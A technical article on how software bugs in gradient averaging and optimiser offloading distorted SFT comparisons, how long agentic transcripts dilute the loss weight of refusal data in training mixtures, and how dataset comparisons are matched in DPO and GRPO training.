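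Limozin and colleagues found that faulty training software had distorted a line of research, although averaging errors were the smaller part of the problem. Reasoning models are usually trained with SFT on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. Mixed-policy methods combine the two, such as by alternating between them, and several papers reported that this works better than doing them in sequence. But many of the SFT models used for comparison in those papers were trained with software that had two faults.

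One error was the mean of means, in the training program OpenRLHF. The other was in DeepSpeed, a library that many training programs use to divide work among GPUs. To save GPU memory, DeepSpeed can keep the optimiser, the part that updates the weights, in the computer's main memory. The gradients from every micro-batch must then reach main memory, but DeepSpeed copied only those from the first micro-batch and dropped the rest without a warning. DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload* introduced this fault in September 2024.

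With eight micro-batches per update, seven eighths of the examples logged as trained on would have had no effect on that update. If the software reshuffled the data for each epoch, about two thirds of the examples would never have affected the weights in three epochs, since (7/8)³ is 0.67. The mixed-policy methods ran on a different program, verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so this fault weakened only the models they were compared with.

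To measure how much the errors hurt performance, Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 maths problems with solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They used three random seeds for each version of the software and averaged the scores on five maths tests and one general-knowledge test.

| Software | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
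| OpenRLHF with both faults | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 | 0.1 |

Fixing the optimiser alone recovered 5.1 of the 5.7 points. Fixing the averaging added 0.8 points on its own and 0.6 on top of the optimiser fix. Limozin and colleagues call this a measurable improvement, but it is close in size to the variation between seeds. With three runs per version, the first gain would have to exceed about 1.9 points to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and the second about 0.7.

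The two faults look different in the training curves. The averaging error made the loss fluctuate from step to step without shifting its mean. The optimiser fault shifted the mean loss and made the gradients look much smaller than they should have been.

### The corrected comparison

With the software errors corrected, SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on six maths tests, compared with 53.2 for SRFT, the best published mixed-policy method. On Llama-3.1-8B, the corrected sequence averaged 43.7 on five tests and SFT alone averaged 33.9, both above the best mixed-policy method's 21.5. Limozin and colleagues suggest that Llama, which saw less maths in pretraining, rarely solves a problem without SFT first, so reinforcement learning has little to reward.

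SRFT's own baseline was weak for a different reason. It used a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers, batches twice as large and a different schedule. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced it, it averaged 48.3 on the tests in the table above, compared with 53.8 with the other papers' settings. The baseline's settings therefore lowered the average by 5.5 points, almost as much as the two software faults together, and correcting them shrank SRFT's lead over SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1. Because three settings changed at once, the result doesn't show how much the learning rate contributed by itself.

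On the Qwen model, SRFT still beat the corrected sequence by 62.5 to 59.9 on three tests outside maths. All the methods had 500 steps of their main training stage, but the sequence also had three epochs of SFT. Its full training would take roughly twice as much compute as the mixed-policy method LUFFY, by Limozin and colleagues' way of estimating it. They therefore also tested a version with only 50 steps of reinforcement learning, at a higher learning rate. It used just over half of LUFFY's compute and still averaged 55.6 on the maths tests, so extra compute does not explain the win on Qwen.

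The 22.2-point gap on Llama is less exact, because the best competing method's score comes from that method's own paper, which used a different prompt format. The format is unlikely to explain most of the gap, since Limozin and colleagues retrained models with two of the mixed-policy methods and the models scored only 14.4 and 15.6. The team also could not confirm the exact SFT set-up behind two of the five methods. A mixed-policy stage might still help a model that has already had proper SFT, since nobody had tested that combination.

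### Faults in comparisons of datasets

The study compared training methods, and the optimiser fault affected only one side of the comparison. When datasets are compared, all arms usually run on the same software, but a fault in that software still may not cancel out.

The optimiser fault may not affect both arms equally, because long examples need more memory. Suppose 8 GPUs each handle 8 examples per update. Chats might fit in a single micro-batch of 8, while transcripts have to be processed one at a time. The fault would then do nothing to the chat arm but would drop seven of every eight transcripts. Both arms would nominally use 64 examples per update, but the transcript arm would actually use 8. The researcher could easily conclude that transcripts teach the behaviour poorly.

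The averaging error can also bias a comparison towards one dataset. In a mixture of ordinary chats and a safety set, smaller micro-batches give short examples more weight. If a researcher reduces the micro-batch size only for the arm with long safety transcripts, those transcripts get less weight in the arm meant to test them.

The small averaging effect that Limozin and colleagues found is a poor guide to such mixtures. Their training solutions averaged 4,200 tokens and none was longer than 8,192, which is less than twice the average. A 4,000-token transcript is 80 times as long as a 50-token refusal. When Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately changed from groups of 32 examples to groups of 4, a win rate fell by 7 points, although the test favoured long answers. The effect on alignment data could therefore be considerably larger than 0.8 points, but neither study measured it.

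The risk is even greater when a researcher compares a new dataset's score with one from someone else's paper, because the two runs may differ in software as well as data, as the mixed-policy methods and their baselines did.

### Which programs have fixes

The table shows the status of the fixes in each program. The entries for OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory date from April 2026, when Limozin and colleagues published their study, and later versions may differ.

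| Program | Fault | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | Averaging | Fixed in October 2024 |
| Unsloth | Averaging | Fixed in October 2024 |
| verl | Averaging | Fixed in November 2025 |
| OpenRLHF | Averaging | Not fixed by April 2026; Limozin and colleagues had submitted a repair |
| LLaMA-Factory | Averaging | Not fixed by April 2026 |
| DeepSpeed | Dropped micro-batches | Fixed in version 0.19.0 (2026) |

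OpenRLHF, LLaMA-Factory and Hugging Face's TRL can all run on DeepSpeed, so their users also need a repaired version of DeepSpeed.

Hugging Face fixed the error by dividing the loss by the number of prediction targets across all micro-batches, but a researcher who writes a custom loss has to use that count explicitly. Otherwise the software divides by the number of micro-batches, and the error returns if the custom loss averages over tokens.

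Faults in this part of the software also tend to return. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on preference training, describes a long history of bugs being fixed and then returning, and reports the most bugs in programs that try to support the most uses. In November 2025 Unsloth had to fix its software again because it was scaling down the loss twice for some models (mmathew23, 2025, *fix qwen3 vl gradient accumulation*). Adam would cancel most of this extra scaling, so it probably distorted the reported loss more than the training. The DeepSpeed release that restored the dropped micro-batches also fixed two related faults.

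### Checks that expose the faults

Even recent versions of training software may contain averaging errors, so a researcher should test the software before comparing datasets. Splitting the same batch in different ways should produce the same update, apart from rounding.

- **Change only the micro-batch size.** Keep the seed, data order and effective batch the same. DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1* reports such a test with a small model and batches of 64, split into micro-batches of 2 or 8. After ten updates the losses differed by 0.103, and after the repair by 0.0002. To catch the averaging error as well, the examples must differ greatly in their number of supervised tokens, because equal counts hide it.
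- **Work through a tiny batch.** NVIDIA's example has one micro-batch with 10 tokens and another with 6. Each token should have a weight of 1/16. A mean of means gives the first ten 1/20 each and the other six 1/12.
- **Compare gradient sizes with another set-up.** DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm* confirmed the repair of the optimiser fault by matching the size of the gradients to a run that kept the optimiser on the GPU, and to verl.
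- **Compare the weights after an update.** In DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step*, a related fault left some weights off by 0.002, about twice the learning rate. The repair reduced the largest difference to less than a hundred-millionth.

Checking only the loss at the first step can miss averaging errors. *ATTUNE* (2026), a work on speeding up training, deliberately inserted faults and recorded how far each one shifted that loss. Turning off per-token averaging shifted it by 0.5%, but shifts of up to about 2% occurred even in runs without faults. Skipping a step that combines gradients across GPUs shifted it by 0.00%, and the system's checks missed the fault. The software computes the first loss before it changes any weights, so a lost gradient can't affect the loss until the next step.

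## Long agentic transcripts in a mixed dataset

When implemented correctly, per-token averaging gives every supervised token in a batch the same weight. In a mixture of chats, refusals and agentic transcripts, each source then counts in proportion to the supervised tokens it supplies. Adding a few thousand long transcripts therefore reduces the weight of everything else in the mixture, including the safety data.

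### Sampling weights and token shares

Developers usually build a mixture by giving each source a sampling weight, the probability that the next training item comes from it. *TrajLong* gives the expected share of training tokens from source i as

$$p_i = \frac{\bar{L}_i \, w_i}{\sum_k \bar{L}_k \, w_k}$$

in which w_i stands for the source's sampling weight and L̄_i the mean length of its items. The formula counts processed tokens. To get a source's share of the supervised tokens, a researcher has to multiply each product by the fraction of that source's tokens that carry loss.

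The table shows the five sources in *TrajLong*'s SFT mixture. The mean lengths follow from its counts. The last column gives the token shares calculated as if the same sampling weights applied to whole conversations.

| Source | Records | Tokens | Mean length | Sampling weight | Token share | Token share if sampling whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service with tools | 278,880 | 1.220 billion | 4,400 | 37.83% | 40.01% | 13% |
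| Tool calling | 707,052 | 3.804 billion | 5,400 | 36.94% | 36.86% | 16% |
| Software engineering | 5,115 | 0.309 billion | 60,400 | 12.47% | 10.07% | 60% |
| General chat | 207,865 | 0.247 billion | 1,200 | 7.58% | 8.08% | 0.7% |
| Web search | 5,968 | 0.152 billion | 25,500 | 5.18% | 4.97% | 10% |

The sampling weights and the actual token shares nearly agree because *TrajLong* samples packed sequences of up to 131,072 tokens, which have similar lengths regardless of content. (Sequences of software transcripts are about three quarters as long as sequences of chats, presumably because a long transcript often leaves too little room for another.) If it sampled whole conversations instead, the 5,115 software transcripts would supply 60% of the tokens and general chat less than 1%. Readers therefore learn little from a sampling weight of 12% unless the paper also states the unit of sampling.

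### Two percent of the examples and 14% of the tokens

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, describes an SFT mixture of 22.2 million examples and 40.8 billion tokens. The 425,000 agentic and tool-use examples are about 2% of the examples but 14.2% of the tokens. The true agentic share is higher, because a quarter of the mixture repeats data from an earlier training stage that also included agentic transcripts.

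| Source | Examples | Share of examples | Mean length | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and identity | 259,000 | 1.2% | 360 | 0.22% |
| Agentic and tool use | 425,000 | 1.9% | 13,700 | 14.2% |
| Questions on long documents | 151,000 | 0.7% | 47,100 | 17.3% |
| Whole mixture | 22.2 million | 100% | 1,800 | 100% |

An average gradient step included about 27 safety examples and 44 agentic ones. The safety examples totaled about 9,500 tokens and the agentic ones about 600,000. The developers averaged the loss per token, so the agentic examples had far more weight in it.

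These token counts include prompts, so they are not exact loss weights. For example, the questions on long documents consist mostly of prompt text, which the model isn't trained to reproduce, so their weight in the loss must be well below 17.3%.

### How transcripts dilute a safety set

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 refusals of 100 supervised tokens each and 90,000 chats of 400 each. A developer adds agentic transcripts of 4,000 supervised tokens each and leaves the rest unchanged. Training lasts one epoch, with per-token averaging and 100 examples per batch. The last column shows the refusals' share of the loss, summed over all steps, relative to the run without transcripts.

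| Transcripts added | Refusals' share of examples | Refusals' share of supervised tokens | Steps | Total weight of the refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 2.7% | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 9.9% | 2.4% | 1,010 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 9.1% | 1.3% | 1,100 | 53% |
| 50,000 | 6.7% | 0.4% | 1,500 | 23% |

With 10,000 transcripts, the refusals are still 9% of the examples, but their total weight has fallen by almost half, which a developer who only counts examples would not notice.

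Suppose the developer wants to know how the transcripts affect safety, and compares the model trained with 10,000 of them to the model trained with none. The first model helps with more harmful requests. It may have learned to comply from the transcripts, since the agents in them carry out nearly every instruction. But the refusals also had about half as much weight in that run as in the other, which might have produced the same result even if the transcripts were harmless.

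Two more runs could distinguish between these explanations. One leaves out the transcripts and multiplies the loss on the refusals by about 0.5, so that they have the same total weight as in the run with transcripts. If this model also helps with harmful requests more often, dilution is enough to explain the result. The other run includes the transcripts and multiplies the loss on the refusals by about 1.9 to restore their original weight. If this model is still less safe, the transcripts reduce safety in some way other than dilution. Changing the loss weight is better than removing or repeating refusals, because that would also change how many situations the model sees or how often it sees them.

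The batch size matters as much as the token share. If each batch holds about 37,000 supervised tokens instead of 100 examples, adding 10,000 transcripts raises the number of steps from 1,000 to about 2,080. The refusals' share of each batch still halves, but there are about twice as many batches, so their total weight does not change. However, one model then receives about twice as many updates as the other, which is a different problem for the comparison.

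For the same reason, a control with extra chats can fail even when its token count matches. Replacing the 10,000 transcripts with 100,000 chats gives the same 77 million supervised tokens and the same 1.3% share for the refusals. But at 100 examples per batch, that run takes 2,000 steps and the refusals keep 96% of their original weight, so the control would reproduce almost none of the dilution it was meant to reproduce.

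*Jais 3* used batches with a fixed number of tokens. Removing the agentic data would have raised the safety data's token share from 0.22% to about 0.26% and reduced the number of steps per epoch by about a seventh. These two changes would roughly cancel over the whole run.

### Nemotron 3 Super's two stages

NVIDIA changed how it averaged the loss partway through SFT. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters whose SFT mixture contained a much larger proportion of agentic data than its predecessor's. NVIDIA found that a single stage of SFT caused a "marked degradation" on tasks with long inputs and short outputs, so it split SFT into two stages. The first stage averages the loss per token, and the second averages it per sequence to keep long outputs from dominating.

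This is a plausible remedy. If a 20-token answer about a long document shares a batch with a 10,000-token reasoning trace, the answer gets 0.2% of the weight in the first stage and half in the second. In the mixture with 10,000 transcripts, the refusals' share of the loss would also rise, from 1.3% to 9.1%.

But the second stage changed several other things. It used 85% of the first stage's mixture and added long-context data with up to 512,000 tokens per example. The maximum sequence length doubled to 512,000 tokens, and the number of packed sequences per batch fell from 64 to 32. The long-context data alone might have restored performance on long inputs. NVIDIA's account of SFT includes no run that changed only the loss, so the reported recovery is weak evidence for the new averaging. Nor does it include any comparison of refusals between the stages, although the mixture contained a substantial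 collection of safety data.

(The model also learned to predict several tokens ahead, through an auxiliary loss with a weight of 0.3. That loss was per-token, so if it stayed the same in the second stage, long outputs kept some of their advantage.)

*Jais 3*, published seven months later, used per-token averaging throughout. Neither report compares the two approaches, and developers evidently disagree about which is better.

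### Dividing by the unmasked tokens

Kolekar, Genc and colleagues (2026), in *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL*, describe another way to limit the weight of long transcripts. They trained agents that answer advertisers' questions using 15 tools. They excluded tool outputs from the loss and divided the loss by the number of supervised tokens, "so long tool-heavy trajectories do not dominate the gradient by length".

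Whether this works depends on which unmasked tokens the software counts. For example, a batch might contain one 500-token chat with 400 supervised tokens and one 40,000-token transcript with 4,000 supervised tokens.

| The loss on each example is divided by | Weight of the chat | Weight of the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Its own unmasked tokens | 50% | 50% |
| All unmasked tokens in the batch | 9% | 91% |
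| All tokens in the batch, masked or not | 9% | 91% |
| All its own tokens, masked or not | 89% | 11% |

The claim is correct only if each transcript has its own denominator, rather than one shared across the batch. With a shared denominator, counting masked tokens doesn't change the relative weights. With separate denominators, counting only unmasked tokens raises the transcript's weight from 11% to 50%, which is the opposite direction from what the claim suggests. The masking itself keeps a long tool output from adding to the loss.

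Kolekar and colleagues don't say which denominator they used, but they describe their SFT as equivalent to minimising the divergence between the teacher model's distribution of transcripts and their own model's. That description fits a summed loss and, approximately, a loss with a shared denominator, but not one with separate denominators, which give a token in a long transcript less weight than one in a short transcript. If the description is accurate, longer transcripts got more weight.

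*TrajLong*'s loss formula is similarly incomplete. It divides the loss on one record by the number of unmasked tokens in that record, but does not show how the software combines losses across records. A paper can make this clear by writing out the loss for a whole batch, as *Nemotron 3 Super* does.

### Why token share can overstate influence

Agentic transcripts can have less influence on training than their share of tokens suggests, because most of their text is excluded from the loss. *TrajLong*'s coding transcripts average 82,600 tokens, of which about 18,600 are supervised. Its search transcripts average 65,900 tokens, of which about 6,500 are supervised, fewer than some solutions to maths problems contain.

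This also complicates a masking test in *TrajLong*, which trained a model on 30 billion tokens of general text and 10 billion tokens of transcripts, once with loss on every transcript token and once with loss only on the assistant's. After the same SFT, the masked version scored between 0.1 and 2.8 points lower on six of seven tests and higher on the seventh, a test of financial search. If the loss gave every supervised token equal weight, masking also cut the transcripts' share of the loss from 25% to between 3% and 7%, depending on the mix of coding and search. The lower scores may come from this smaller share as well as from the lack of loss on tool outputs.

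Masked text can still influence training. *ACC* (Su, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a masked tool output receives a gradient indirectly, through the later tokens whose prediction depends on it. The paper also divides the loss on a transcript into the part that trains the choice of the next tool call and the part that trains the final answer. In a transcript with 50 tool calls, the final answer may be a small fraction of the supervised tokens, so a large share of agentic data mostly teaches a model how to choose the next tool call.

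Su and colleagues argue that the signal from the final answer weakens as it passes back through the intermediate turns. This seems overstated, because a transformer can use any earlier tool output directly when it writes the answer. Still, they found that training on the answer alone helped substantially. They converted 10,802 transcripts into questions that the model had to answer from the collected tool outputs, without calling any tools. Training on these raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 50.2 to 68.3 on MRCR, a test of finding the right passage in a long conversation.

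Long outputs also contain many tokens that the model already predicts well. For a correct token with probability p, and therefore a loss of −log p, the gradient with respect to the token's score is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

where z is the score that the model converts into a probability. A token with a loss of 0.1 has a gradient of about 0.10 in size. A token with a loss of 1.5 has one of about 0.78, eight times as large.

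Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, measured how common easy tokens are in reasoning traces. They collected correct solutions to the same set of about 500,000 maths problems from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and trained several smaller models on each set of solutions. In the DeepSeek-R1 solutions, about 55% of the tokens had a loss below 0.1 before training and about 75% did after it. Words that begin a new reasoning step, such as "Perhaps" and "Another", were much harder, averaging a loss of 1.53 after training. The corresponding words in the gpt-oss-120b solutions averaged a similar 1.78.

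The overall training loss differed much more, at 0.2 to 0.3 on data from DeepSeek-R1 and about 0.6 on data from gpt-oss-120b. Li and colleagues call this a dilution effect, in which a larger proportion of routine tokens lowers the average. All four models they trained did better on average after learning from gpt-oss-120b, so the lower loss did not indicate better data.

Suppose a mixture contains a 400-token chat and a 4,000-token transcript. Half the chat's tokens are easy, with a loss of 0.02, and half are hard, with a loss of 1.5. In the transcript, 90% of tokens are easy and 10% are hard. The chat has 9% of the tokens but produces 29% of the total gradient, if one adds up the gradient sizes for each token. Easy tokens also enlarge the denominator for every example in the batch, but this reduces all gradients uniformly, which has little effect under Adam. Refusals would then lose less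 influence than their token share suggests.

There are two reasons for caution. First, Li and colleagues studied maths solutions, and agentic transcripts may have a different proportion of easy tokens, although much of a tool call is fixed syntax or file names copied from earlier text. Second, refusals can also be easy. Once a model has learned a standard refusal, further examples of it produce almost no gradient. If training on the transcripts then starts to weaken the refusals, the loss on the refusal examples rises and their gradients grow again, which would partly counteract the dilution.

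### Truncating and splitting transcripts

The simplest way to reduce the token share of long transcripts is to shorten them. In the example with 10,000 transcripts, keeping only the first 1,000 supervised tokens of each would raise the refusals' token share from 1.3% to 2.1%. But an agent reports what it did at the end of a transcript, and it may also admit a failure or decline to take a harmful last step there. Truncation removes these parts and keeps the routine work before them.

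Another method is to remove long examples entirely. *Jais 3* dropped 6,917 conversations with more than 131,072 tokens each. These were 0.03% of the examples, but they held at least 900 million tokens, equivalent to more than 2% of the final mixture.

Removing long examples can lower a model's scores. When Li and colleagues dropped the longest 20% of the DeepSeek-R1 solutions and kept the number of training steps the same, average scores on five maths tests fell by 2.9 to 6.5 points. When they instead dropped the 20% with the highest proportion of reasoning steps containing words like "Perhaps" and "Alternatively", scores rose by 1.7 to 3.1 points. In another experiment, deleting a random tenth of the reasoning steps from every DeepSeek-R1 solution did little harm. The long solutions thus contained both redundant and useful text, and length alone was a poor way to tell them apart.

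A developer can keep all the text by splitting each transcript into one example per turn, with the earlier turns as context and loss only on the last turn. This leaves the number of supervised tokens unchanged, so with per-token averaging the refusals' share of the loss stays at 1.3%. Per-sequence averaging normally keeps a long transcript from counting more than a short example, but splitting undoes this. If each of the 10,000 transcripts has 50 turns, they become 500,000 examples, and the refusals' share falls from 9.1% to 1.7%. At 100 examples per batch, an epoch also grows from 1,100 steps to 6,000.

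Splitting is also expensive for transcripts of this length. One with 50 equally long turns requires about 25 times as many processed tokens afterwards.

### Budgets based on convergence

Huawei's *AgentOmnia* (2026) sets the size of each source by how much data the model needs to learn from it. The developers fine-tuned the model on each source of transcripts separately and estimated how much training it took for the validation score to level off. They then allocated examples in proportion to these estimates:

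$$n_i = N\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

where c_i is the amount of data that source i needed and N is the total, about 53,000 examples. The aim is to keep large sources from dominating and to give difficult ones enough data.

This is more principled than mixing sources by their original size, but it doesn't account for length, because the budget is measured in examples. If two sources each need 2,000 examples, and one averages 1,000 supervised tokens per example and the other 10,000, they receive equal budgets but the second supplies 91% of the supervised tokens. With per-token averaging, a developer would have to measure convergence in tokens or adjust the loss weights afterwards.

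The method also seems unsuitable for safety data. A model fine-tuned only on refusals might reach a stable refusal rate after a few hundred examples, because that run includes no examples of compliance. The formula would then assign refusals a very small budget. But the full mixture also contains thousands of transcripts in which the assistant complies, so that budget may be far too small. Varying the number of refusals within the full mixture would be a safer way to estimate it.

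*AgentOmnia* raised its base model's pass rate on a set of difficult agent tasks from 9.2% to 37.1%. That gain reflects the new transcripts and reinforcement learning as well as the budgets, and the paper's description of SFT does not compare convergence-based budgets with any other kind.

### Evidence about safety behaviour

None of these developers measured how diluting safety data with agentic transcripts affects a model's safety. Measuring this would require varying the transcripts or the averaging while keeping the safety set the same, and testing how the model handles harmful requests.

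Some of them did measure related behaviour. Kolekar and colleagues had experts check how often their agent revealed confidential information. On ordinary prompts the rate was 11.8% after SFT and 2.9% after further reinforcement learning, but they didn't vary the averaging or the amount of other data in SFT. *AgentOmnia* reports gains in all ten of its ability categories, including reliability and safety. These are pass rates on agent tasks after the complete training process, so they provide little evidence about refusals or the SFT mixture. The *Jais 3* developers compared safety with and without the system prompt but didn't make the same comparison for the agentic data.

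Other experiments suggest that long transcripts could affect safety, but they don't show how large the effect would be. Ren and colleagues' models complied with more harmful requests after training on maths solutions with long reasoning traces. That training included no safety data, which means long examples can weaken refusals in ways other than diluting safety data. Baines and colleagues found that 164 conflicting examples among 8,192 could reverse a learned preference, which suggests that the assistant's behaviour in the transcripts could matter more than their share of tokens.

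The four runs described for the 10,000 refusals would test dilution directly, and a model with a few billion parameters would be enough for a first result. The tests should include harmful requests in both agentic tasks and chat, since the transcripts may weaken refusals more in one setting than in the other. Each run would also need several random seeds and several answers to each prompt. In the *Jais 3* safety tests, the same model answered some prompts safely in one run and unsafely in another.

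## Matching and averaging in preference training and reinforcement learning

After SFT, developers usually train a model further on comparisons between answers, on rewards for its own answers, or on both. Researchers comparing datasets for these stages face the same choices about matching and averaging as in SFT. The choices are more complicated here because preference examples come in pairs and, in reinforcement learning, the model generates the answers it is trained on.

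### Prompts and pairs

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or a model judged better. Researchers call the better response "chosen" and the other "rejected". The size of a preference dataset can mean its number of prompts or its number of pairs. These can differ a lot, because four responses to one prompt make six possible pairs.

Lambert and colleagues tested whether extra response pairs can replace extra prompts. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 64,000 prompts and four responses to each, and built sets of 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs from it. Four responses form six pairs, so the largest set contains nearly all of the roughly 384,000 possible pairs. Training on it gave about the same average score as training on the smallest set, and scores on three of the tests fell slightly as the number of pairs per prompt grew. Several scores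 rose noticeably when the team instead added new prompts to a dataset.

At the same batch size and number of epochs, 383,000 pairs take six times as many updates as 64,000. The largest set therefore probably had an advantage in training as well as in pairs, and still did no better. This also helps to interpret the test with new prompts, where the larger sets would have received more updates too. If six times as many updates on the same prompts bring no gain, extra updates are unlikely to explain the gains from new prompts. (The two tests used different data, so this is not conclusive.)

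For most comparisons of preference data, then, the number of distinct prompts is the better quantity to match. Prompts already seen in SFT may help slightly less. The model scored slightly lower with 100,000 prompts from the SFT mixture than with unused prompts from the same sources, although the team's best mixture combined both kinds.

A researcher can fix both the prompts and the responses and vary only the judgements. Lambert and colleagues had five models judge the same responses to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Training on the five sets of judgements gave average scores between 56.6 and 57.3, so the choice of judge made little difference. In other tests, they kept the prompts and changed the responses. Scores improved when some of the responses came from the model they were about to train, and when new responses and judgements replaced those in existing datasets. New responses may also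 differ in length, which has a separate effect on preference training.

### DPO with and without length normalization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without first building a separate model to predict rewards. For a prompt x with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

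Here π_θ is the probability the model assigns to a response, and π_ref is the probability assigned by a frozen copy made before DPO. β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the margin m grows, so training makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the frozen copy.

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a long response contributes more terms to the margin. Length-normalized DPO divides each part by the length of its response:

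$$m_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one 200. The table uses values of β from the Tülu 3 experiments.

| | Plain DPO, β = 0.1 | Length-normalized DPO, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each chosen token | 0.1 | 0.0125 |
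| Weight of each rejected token | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Total weight of the chosen response | 40 | 5 |
| Total weight of the rejected response | 20 | 5 |
| Change in margin if every token's log-probability rises by 0.01 | +0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows the problem with plain DPO. If a model becomes slightly more confident in a style that both responses share, every token in both becomes a little more probable. The plain margin then grows and the loss falls, although the model has learned nothing about which response is better. This happens only because the chosen response is longer. If the rejected response were longer, the same change would raise the loss.

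Normalization removes the shortcut but not the preference for length in the data. If the chosen responses are usually longer, both losses discourage the model from stopping where the rejected response stopped.

Suppose a researcher compares this dataset with one whose chosen and rejected responses are equally long. The dataset with longer chosen responses may do better with plain DPO than with the normalized version, especially if the final judge favours long answers. For each dataset, the researcher should report the average length of the chosen responses, the rejected responses and the trained model's answers. Repeating the comparison using only pairs whose two responses are similar in length would show how much of a lead depends on length.

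The two losses also differ in strength. At the values of β in the table, a token in a 50-token response has the same weight in both losses, and a token in a longer response has less weight in the normalized one. Each loss therefore needs its own tuning, but the Tülu 3 comparison did not tune them equally. Tülu 3 trained an early SFT model on UltraFeedback and reported the following average scores.

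| Loss | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| Plain | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Normalized | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 |
| Normalized | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| Normalized | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Normalized | 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |
| Normalized | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
| Normalized | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |

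Lambert and colleagues concluded that length-normalized DPO works best. But they tried six settings for it and one for plain DPO, and they trained the best normalized run for one epoch and the plain run for three. Going from three epochs to one raised the normalized score by 3.9 points, and plain DPO might have gained from the same change. At three epochs and the same learning rate, none of the normalized runs beat plain DPO by more than half a point. The theoretical case for normalization is good, but this experiment adds little evidence for it.

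A shared learning rate can also reverse the ranking of two preference datasets. The team trained its 70-billion-parameter model on two mixtures and chose the second as the final one.

| Learning rate | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.17 | 74.35 |

Mixture 1 leads at the higher rate and mixture 2 at the lower one. When each mixture is trained at its best rate, mixture 2 leads by 1.6 points. The model's scores varied by 2.6 points between seeds in SFT, so chance may account for part of the reversal between rates.

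### What reinforcement learning can hold fixed

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, a program or another model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of answer i is

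$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r_i is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. Training pushes up the probability of answers with a positive advantage and pushes down the rest.

A researcher who compares two sets of prompts can match the number of prompts, answers per prompt, and updates, but can't fix the number of generated tokens in advance, because answer length depends on the model and changes during training. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled 8 answers to each of 128 maths problems, for 1,024 answers per batch. Each answer could have up to 8,192 tokens, so a batch could contain up to 8.4 million generated tokens. They found that models often wrote more when trained on harder problems. Because the extra text was an effect of the data, correcting for length might remove part of what the researcher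 wants to measure.

Researchers can stop every run at the same total of generated tokens, but the number of updates then differs between runs. A lower limit on answer length reduces the possible difference, but it also changes the training signal, because an answer that reaches the limit counts as wrong even if its reasoning was sound. Liu and colleagues tested a method that leaves such answers out of training. It helped considerably with a limit of about 8,000 tokens but much less with 20,000, where many of the cut-off answers were repeating themselves or would never have ended.

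Equal numbers of answers can also carry very different amounts of information. If all the answers in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model, apart from any extra terms in the loss. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a success rate of p for each answer, the share of groups of eight with mixed results is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

| Success rate | Groups with mixed results | Useful prompts in a batch of 128 |
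|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 127 |
| 90% | 57% | 73 |
| 99% | 8% | 10 |

This matters for safety training, where a model may already refuse most harmful requests. A batch of requests that it refuses 99% of the time provides less than a tenth as many useful groups as a batch it refuses half the time.

DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, discards groups with uniform results and samples more until the batch is full. This equalises the number of useful groups, but at a 99% success rate it requires about 13 times as many answers as it keeps. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a single failure among eight answers has an advantage of about −2.6, compared with −1 in an evenly split group. Liu and colleagues found that removing this division made training more stable on easy problems, where rewards were nearly uniform.

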